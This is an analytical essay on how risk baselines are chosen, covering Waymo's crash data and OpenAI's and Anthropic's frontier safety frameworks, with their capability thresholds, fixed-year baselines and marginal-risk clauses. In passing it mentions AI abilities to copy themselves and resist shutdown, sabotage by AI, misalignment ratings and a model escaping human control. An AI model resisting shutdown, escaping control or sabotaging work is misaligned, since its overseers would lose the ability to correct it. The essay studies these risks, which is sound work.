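Waymo does not report deaths separately because they are so rare that it has not driven far enough to show a difference. Suppose self-driving cars crash half as often as human drivers, and human drivers would have had 16 crashes over the same distance. The self-driving cars will have 8 on average, and the 95% interval for a count of 8 runs from about 3.5 to 15.8, which just excludes 16. That distance therefore gives slightly better than even odds of detecting the improvement.

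| Outcome | Human rate, per million miles | Miles until 16 are expected |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 4 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 10 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 76 million |
| Death | 0.0134 | 1.2 billion |

The death rate used here is the 2022 national figure from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, so it includes freeways and rural roads. At that rate, we would expect about 3.6 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even zero deaths would not quite show a difference from the national rate, because the 95% interval for a count of zero extends to 3.7.

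The same problem affects small samples of less severe crashes. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have had a 15% chance of having none.

Counting deaths and serious injuries together makes a result possible sooner, but it could hide an increase in deaths if serious injuries fall. Waymo also offers indirect evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test how the system handles situations in which human drivers had fatal crashes, but they can't reveal new kinds of fatal error.

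### Who gets hurt

Waymo's figures show no sign that its robotaxis protect their passengers at the expense of everyone else. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had (7 instead of 93), 86% fewer that injured cyclists (9 instead of 65), and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists (8 instead of 43).

People in other cars have benefited less. Subtracting the crashes in which the Waymo's own airbags fired from all airbag crashes gives the rate of crashes in which only another vehicle's airbags fired, which is 0.24 per million miles for Waymo and 0.55 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 56%, compared with 95% for airbags in the Waymo itself. The reduction was also smaller, at 48%, for front-to-rear crashes with injuries, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, but a robotaxi can do little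 about a driver who runs into it from behind.

Tesla's measure mostly leaves out pedestrians. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and a major one only if a restraint deploys. Hitting an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h slows a two-tonne car by only about 2 km/h. Tesla would not count this crash unless a restraint deployed, even if the pedestrian died.

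### At least as good overall

European transport engineers have a rule for choosing this kind of baseline, called GAMAB (from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). It requires a new transport system to pose no more risk overall than an equivalent existing one. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB as one of several ways to decide how much risk is acceptable.

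GAMAB judges safety overall, so it permits trade-offs. A new metro could have more accidents at its doors if a large enough drop in collisions made up for them. For robotaxis, the same reasoning would allow more injured cyclists in exchange for fewer injured passengers, although Waymo's figures show reductions for both. To rule this out, a regulator would have to apply the test to each group separately.

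The rule also leaves open which existing system is equivalent. If it is the average driver on the same streets, Waymo passes for injuries and serious injuries, but nobody yet knows whether it passes for deaths. If it is a professional taxi driver, the data needed to apply the test don't exist. If it is whatever is on the road at the time, the standard becomes stricter as older cars are scrapped, so a system that only just passed in 2026 could fail ten years later without becoming more dangerous.

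## OpenAI and Anthropic: severe harm measured against the tools of an earlier year

When AI models are judged by what they add to the tools already available, the standard loosens over time. As those tools improve, each new model adds less to them, so a dangerous model can look like a small step. OpenAI and Anthropic limit this effect in parts of their safety policies by comparing new models with the tools of a named past year.

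Both policies deal with harms that have not happened yet, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Each company decides how bad an outcome has to be for its policy to cover it, then sets a *capability threshold*, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to cause that outcome. When a model crosses a threshold, the policy calls for stronger safeguards, though since February 2026 Anthropic has presented some of these as recommendations for the whole industry rather than its own promises.

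### How bad is bad enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The invented cases A, B and C are all far below this threshold. At 60 extra deaths a year, C would take more than 33 years to reach 2,000 deaths, and OpenAI does not specify a period over which to count the harm.

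OpenAI's two thresholds for severe harm equate one death or grave injury with very roughly $100 million of economic damage. The scale in the survey of 272 experts implied at most $1 million a death, so OpenAI requires far more economic damage, relative to deaths, than the survey did.

OpenAI sets a lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. That document covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. An accident that killed 100 people would therefore exceed this threshold but fall well below the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. It chose the higher threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says that its other safety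 work covers lesser harms.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, does not put a number on "catastrophic" harm. It uses the word in its plain meaning and gives two examples, threats to humanity's existence and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It comes closest to a number in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which concerns events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Even that comparison depends on which death count is used. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, while countries had reported about 5.4 million deaths from the disease. An attack that killed 8 million people would exceed the reported count but fall well short of the WHO estimate.

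Leaving out the number prevents anyone at the company from dismissing a scenario because it falls just short. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic applies the word consistently.

Google DeepMind and Meta also defined their thresholds in words in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold covered help that adds expected harm on a severe scale, and Meta's covered models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Both imply a comparison with what attackers could do without the model.

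### OpenAI's five criteria

Severity alone is not enough for OpenAI to track an ability closely. The risk has to meet all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the ability to cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can follow how close models are to causing it.
3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
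4. Net new: nobody could currently bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools but no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could stop it from following.

Three areas met OpenAI's criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the criteria.

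A weapon that states have had for decades still counts as "net new" if AI would let a lone amateur make it or greatly reduce the cost of making it. The criterion excludes harm that the same people could already do on the same scale at the same cost. OpenAI gives tools "available as of 2021" as an example of the baseline, but also requires that the outcome be out of reach "currently". The comparison leaves out frontier AI at either date, so the choice between them affects only other tools, such as laboratory equipment and ordinary software.

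The fifth criterion considers the time horizon and excludes a harm that builds up slowly if somebody could still repair it. The chatbot conversations described earlier show why a company might find that reasonable. The estimated share of bad replies about suicide and self-harm fell steeply within months after OpenAI changed its default model, and a harm that a software update can reduce so quickly seems less urgent than an epidemic. However, the update did nothing for people whom earlier replies had hurt. A feasible remedy also helps only if somebody notices the problem, and a standing condition like C may go unnoticed for years.

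The criteria immediately affected how OpenAI treated persuasion, which its first framework had included and the 2025 version dropped. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers need societal solutions, but it does not specify which criterion persuasion fails. The fifth is a natural candidate because false beliefs usually spread gradually and people can correct them, although a country can't easily rerun an election that a disinformation campaign has swung.

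OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, such as election interference, among its systemic risks. The framework sets no capability tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI prefers monitoring for it after release to testing for it beforehand. OpenAI therefore considers manipulation when meeting its legal obligations, but does not count it under its own definition of severe harm.

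The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes the requirement that a threat pass every test. A severe danger that nobody yet knows how to measure would fail. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, called "research categories", of abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet qualify. The list includes a model's ability to copy itself, to resist shutdown, and to help with nuclear weapons. OpenAI studies these abilities and sometimes adjusts its safeguards, but it has not set thresholds for them.

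### Where the policies name a year

Neither company uses a fixed-year baseline throughout.

| Ability | OpenAI's comparison | Anthropic's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known weapons | Tools of 2021 | No year |
| Helping to make novel weapons | No year | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Cyberattacks | No year | No separate threshold |
| Speeding up AI research | Researchers' output and the rate of progress in 2024 | Earlier progress without significant help from AI |

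OpenAI has two levels for each ability, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI had already released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, although some authors would call this a "pre-AI" baseline.

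Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a different user, a team with millions of dollars and well-trained scientists. It depends on whether a model could replace the rare expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without this baseline, the threshold might never apply, because once one widely available model could do the expert's work, no team would need to recruit the expert and later models would not be replacing anyone.

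Small increases in risk can add up in the same way. If each new model makes an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the last one did, no single release looks alarming compared with its predecessor. But after ten releases the attacker is about six times as likely to succeed (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), and a comparison with a fixed year shows that whole increase.

The drawback is that a fixed-year rating eventually stops distinguishing between new models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models it launched in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biological and chemical capabilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, reports no "distinct step change" in biology, only mixed differences from earlier models. Both results can be right, because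 a model can be far more helpful than the tools of 2021 but hardly more helpful than last year's models.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the High threshold because it could not rule out that the model gives such help, even though it had no direct evidence that the model does.

OpenAI also mixes baselines within a single scale. The *Frontier Governance Framework* places a model in the lowest tier for weapons risks if it offers minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, but gives no year for that comparison. The next tier compares the model with the tools of 2021. If public information has improved enough since then, a model could fit both tiers, because it could add almost nothing to what anyone can now find online and still give a novice far more help than the tools of 2021 did.

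The thresholds for cyberattacks compare a model with its targets. Under OpenAI's September 2026 restatement, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened" real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The test doesn't mention a year, but its standard changes as defenders repair their systems, so a model that met it one year could fall short the next without becoming less capable.

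OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet this threshold. By then OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It also promised to "evolve" the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still assesses the same three areas and uses the same two levels, and both GPT-6.2 models are Critical for cybersecurity.

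### One trial, several baselines

How much the baseline year matters depends on how useful AI was at the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet and the other could use AI models, and both attempted the same series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

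The AI group did somewhat better on most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with no effect or a substantial one.

The internet group is a fair stand-in for the tools of 2021, though its members searched the internet of 2025. The trial does not establish that the models of mid-2025 gave novices meaningful help beyond that baseline. It had no group using the models of 2023, but if the 2025 models barely improved on the internet, those of 2023 probably did no better, and baselines of 2021 and 2023 would give nearly the same answer. Compared with the tools of December 2026, the models in the trial would probably add nothing, since a novice could use a newer model instead.

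The comparison changes once AI becomes clearly useful. In a hypothetical trial, four groups of 100 novices attempt the same task, and 30 succeed in the group using the new model under review.

| Tools of the comparison group | Successes | Extra successes with the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 3.0 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 12 | 30 − 12 = 18 | 2.5 |
| Other AI models available now | 28 | 30 − 28 = 2 | 1.1 |

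Here, moving the baseline from 2021 to 2023 changes the effect little, while moving it to the present removes nine tenths of it. The 2021 baseline gives the best estimate of how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do, and the present baseline gives the best estimate of what would happen if the developer withheld this one model and nothing else changed.

A fixed-year baseline also gets harder to measure over time. Search engines now display AI-written answers, and a novice recruited in 2026 may have learned the basics from a chatbot. Researchers can ask a comparison group to avoid AI, but they can't recreate the conditions of 2021, so they increasingly have to estimate the baseline instead of measuring it. And a trial of novices can't establish how much AI would help the well-funded team Anthropic describes, whose members already have the skills that novices lack.

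### How fast is AI research moving?

Both companies watch for AI that speeds up AI development, because dangerous abilities could then appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. OpenAI rates a model High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline. A model meets one of the two tests for Critical if it causes a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for example in four weeks instead of about twenty, and this pace is sustained for several months.

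EconoTimes reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High on this measure and Sol did not, so the fixed-year baseline still distinguishes one new model from another here. If OpenAI compared its researchers with themselves a year earlier, when they already had AI assistants, the same model would probably seem to add less.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, so a doubled year has to bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Progress at five times the normal rate, as in OpenAI's Critical test, would mean a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000. The comparison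 is rough because OpenAI counts model generations instead of computing power and efficiency, but Anthropic's doubling test is clearly much easier to meet.

Anthropic requires the doubled rate to hold against both the progress it would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without them. The July 2026 revision settled a case in which the two baselines give different results. Suppose that progress used to bring a factor of 9 a year, and that without AI's help it would now have slowed to a factor of 3. If AI tools keep it at 9, each year brings what would otherwise have taken two years, since 3 × 3 is 9, but progress is no faster than it was in the past.

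Anthropic decided that AI does not cross the threshold when a slowdown in progress cancels out its help, because progress will stay on trend rather than accelerate if the two continue to cancel out. The same difficulty arises with Immerman's patient, whose doctor slows a disease without stopping it. In both cases, a comparison with the past hides a large effect because something else works against it. Anthropic's reasoning suits a threshold intended to detect runaway acceleration, but it is less suited to early warning, since AI's contribution could already be very large when the slowdown ends.

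### A limit on probability instead

A company could also state directly how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, compare such *risk thresholds* with capability thresholds. In its simplest form, a risk threshold is a limit p on the probability of a harm of at least size S within a period T:

P(harm of size S or worse within T) ≤ p.

For example, a company might promise to keep the chance that its models cause an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10,000 a year. Without the period, the number is easy to misread, because the same limit allows a chance of about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. If ten companies each ran the maximum risk, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. A single limit also applies equally to 1,000 deaths and 100 million. The company could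 instead set several limits, with lower probabilities for larger harms.

The formula still needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit on how much an AI system may *increase* the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Suppose the yearly chance of such damage is 0.5% with the tools of 2021, 0.7% with the AI models of 2023, 0.9% with the tools available now, and 1% once a new model is released. If the limit is an increase of 0.2 percentage points, the new model exceeds it when compared with 2021 (an increase of 0.5 points) or 2023 (0.3), but stays within it when compared with the present (0.1).

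Companies have preferred capability thresholds mainly because risk is much harder to estimate. Aviation regulators can require that a catastrophic failure be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, because engineers have long records of how often parts fail. To calculate the risk of an AI-assisted attack, a company would have to estimate how many people would attempt one, how much the model would help them and how often its safeguards would fail. Existing estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ enormously, for example between the forecasting tournaments and the survey of 272 experts.

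Testers can measure a capability fairly quickly before release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November. But its most important finding was about safeguards. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in one of SecureBio's misuse tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards planned for release had refused throughout. A capability threshold would put the early variant and its replacement at the same level if they had the same abilities, whereas a risk estimate could account for the refusals.

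Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. Companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on them until risk estimates become more reliable. The *Preparedness Framework* gives an S in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but no p or T. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic recommends that developers argue convincingly that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Someone who accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and someone who accepts 1 in 100,000 could both agree to either wording.

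## Company clauses that compare a new model with rivals' models

In the hypothetical trial of the previous section, a new model helped 20 more novices succeed than the tools of 2021 did, but only 2 more than the other AI models available at the time. Several AI companies' safety policies include the second kind of comparison, with rivals' current models. They allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival has an equally capable model with weaker ones, because anyone looking for dangerous help could use the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues found language comparing a company's models with its rivals' in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and gave up a commitment to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did.

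### Six frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first decide how dangerous a model is, and may then weaken its safeguards because of what rivals have done. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with rivals' models earlier, when they decide whether it is dangerous enough to need those safeguards. The table gives the clauses' wording as of October 2025.

| Company | What it compares | Possible effect |
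|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's High or Critical system that lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI adjusts the safeguards it requires |
| Anthropic | A rival that has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic lowers its required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind adjusts its security levels |
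| Meta | Whether an attack would happen without "this particular model" | The model stays below the critical threshold |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including models that anyone can download | The model gets a lower capability rating |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, which might include other models | The model stays below the threshold |

Google DeepMind's earlier version, from February 2025, went further. Under it, the company's adoption of its safety protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025.

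OpenAI attaches the most conditions. Its first framework, from 2023, had no such clause, and the April 2025 version added one. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if it

- judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm",
- publicly acknowledges the change,
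- keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and
- shares information to validate that claim.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50%, OpenAI could go down to 51% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, depending on what OpenAI considers a meaningful increase. The clause may also change in the revision of the framework that OpenAI promised in August.

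Meta's wording has the preemption problem, in which Alice's theft counts as harmless because Eve was about to steal the same golf clubs. If two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would be critical, because the attack could still happen with the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. A comparison at this early stage is also harder for outsiders to notice, because the company never has to withdraw a safeguard it had already promised.

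### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments.

The October 2024 version extended the exception to ordinary competition. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and urge the US government to regulate. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research group GovAI, Anthropic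 otherwise still had to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

The February 2026 rewrite dropped that general commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for collective action. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, a RAND report described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher standards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of having them.

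Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix on competitors sets out when the company will hold itself to a stricter standard. The wording below is from the July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as current in December.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development if necessary, while it has a significant lead |
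| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay development if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

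In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is level with it. In 2024 that situation was an exception to a general commitment, but that commitment no longer exists. A single careless competitor with a highly capable model is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but this leaves the decision to the company.

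These promises may soon matter. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic says it has met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. If Anthropic will "imminently" develop a model that does, the first promise depends on whether there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Such evidence would be hard to find, since OpenAI that same month rated one of its own models High for speeding up AI research.

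### How Anthropic reports absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if that model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

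Anthropic's rules for marginal risk apply when it finds that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high, but justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. It must then describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, explain how they affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and governments. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

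Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, discusses both measures even though it rates the risks as low. It defines marginal risk as the risk from Anthropic's systems over and above that from other developers' systems. It defines "absolute" risk in an unusual way, as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. This definition leaves out rivals' real models and practices, so if some rivals have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, the actual total could be much higher than the "absolute" figure.

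Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage by AI and from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated both the marginal and the absolute risk from novel weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Using one rating for both matters little while absolute risk is low, because marginal risk can't be large when absolute risk is small. The difference will matter more as absolute risk rises. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

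The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report's coverage of both measures, but no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects companies to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold. If he is right, companies' decisions will depend less on the figures in these reports than on their judgement at the time.

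The February report also acknowledges a problem with using rivals as the baseline. Anthropic may be making its rivals more capable, because they can train on its models' output (against its terms of service), work out its methods, or benefit from the investment it attracts. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that rivals would pose a risk of 4 if Anthropic did not exist, but pose 6 because of its influence, and that Anthropic's own systems add 1. Its marginal risk is then 1 compared with rivals' systems, but (6 + 1) − 4 = 3 compared with a world without Anthropic. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI increases or reduces risk overall, so the adjustment for its influence on rivals, which is 2 in this example, could also be negative.

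### Why a company might not want to act alone

The argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest for deliberate misuse. Suppose 100 people a year want a model's help with an attack, and each one who gets it has a 1% chance of succeeding. If a rival's model helps all of them, we would expect one successful attack a year, whether or not a second company's model refuses to help. The second company's safeguards would cost money and sometimes block legitimate users without preventing any attacks.

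Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the February risk report, Anthropic lists what it thinks it can achieve by staying at the frontier, such as making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy and giving policymakers credible information about AI.

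This argument depends on the assumption that rivals would not follow a careful company's example, but some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that they might. In its February announcement, Anthropic said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies had adopted similar defences against biological weapons. But a company gives up much less by copying a framework than by losing months of development, so this is only modest evidence that rivals would join a pause. The company also has a financial interest in concluding that the world is better off if Anthropic stays in the lead.

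Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Pausing releases threatens a company's lead less than pausing training does, because the company can still develop models and use them internally. In August, Anthropic had already decided not to release its more powerful "Model 2", but Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

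### When weaker safeguards do add risk

Williams and colleagues question two assumptions in the misuse example: that all 100 attackers know about the rival's model, and that they can easily use it. Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, and some may find it too difficult to use a model that they have to download and run themselves. If 30 of the 100 would use only the second company's model, its safeguards reduce the expected number of attacks from 1 to 0.7 a year. Removing the safeguards would then increase the risk by 43%.

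Another assumption is that two unprotected models are no more useful to an attacker than one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone. If they are right, even attackers who already use the rival's model would benefit when the second company relaxed its safeguards.

For accidents, the argument mostly fails, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Bad advice to one user is still harmful when a rival's chatbot gives bad advice to another. Suppose two companies' chatbots have 50 million users each, and that a chatbot seriously harms 1 user per million with good safeguards and 10 per million without them. If only one company has good safeguards, 550 people are harmed. If that company relaxes its safeguards to match its rival's, the number rises to 1,000. Its safeguards prevent serious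 harm to 450 people whether or not the rival has good safeguards too.

The same is true of a model escaping human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second such model would roughly double the chance, to 1.99% if the two are independent (1 − 0.99²). The two models could also interact, for instance by exchanging code, which would raise the risk further.

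### Judging a rival's safeguards

Even where the argument holds, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because it had not determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold.

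Outside experts with privileged access can also disagree with the developer. Anthropic gave the AI evaluator METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. A competitor would have to make the same judgement with much less information, often from the developer's own publicity.

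Safeguards are even harder to compare. A company may keep some of them secret so that attackers can't work around them, and different techniques can give equal protection. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested rarely refused requests on one misuse test, so a rival who had seen only SecureBio's results would have badly underestimated the protection on the released model.

A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards may lower its own safeguards, while the opposite mistake only leaves its existing safeguards in place, so the two kinds of mistake don't cancel out. Suppose a company assesses five rivals and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any one of them justifies a relaxation. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Competitive pressure probably makes this worse, since the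 company profits from concluding that it can relax its safeguards.

### How small increases add up

Increases much smaller than the 20% in the previous section's example also add up. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe attack was 1% with the tools available in a fixed year, and each new AI release raises that chance by 1% of its previous level.

| Releases since the fixed year | Yearly risk | Increase over the last release | Increase over the fixed-year baseline |
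|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.010% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.051% | 1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.105% | 1% | 10.5% |
| 60 | 1.817% | 1% | 81.7% |

If each release raises the risk by 1%, the risk after ten releases is 10.5% higher than in the fixed year (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105). If six companies each make ten releases, the increase is 82%, and after 70 releases in total the risk has doubled. If each company accepted an increase of up to 5%, no release would exceed the limit when compared with the one before, but the fifth and every later release would exceed it when compared with the fixed year.

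It also matters whether "1%" means one per cent of the existing risk or one percentage point. If each release added one percentage point, ten releases would raise the yearly risk from 1% to 11%. Anthropic's 2024 clause used the word "small", which a company could apply to either increase.

Williams and colleagues distinguish this slow accumulation from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company lowers its safeguards and several others quickly follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", and suggested that they harmonise their practices. But agreeing on one way to compare models with rivals' would not solve the problem, because every row of the table already uses the same method.

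Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, propose that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models. They also want developers to be more open about the factors behind a risk, and to prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline would let readers notice when a company changed comparisons, though it wouldn't make any model safer. Dating the baseline would also help, because "other developers' systems", the baseline in Anthropic's February report, refers to a different set of models every few weeks.

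### Whether marginal risk is the right measure

A more basic objection is that a company should not get credit for other companies' failures. Williams and colleagues point out that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people. They also describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have become ill anyway, so each mine's marginal contribution is zero. Some courts hold every owner liable in such cases.

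Defenders of marginal risk can reply that it answers a different question from liability. A company deciding whether to keep a costly safeguard needs to know how many people it will protect, which depends partly on what rivals do. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, since a trial can show how much a model adds to other tools. There is a precedent in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do. But regulators oversee those laboratories strictly, so none of them can lower the standard for the rest.

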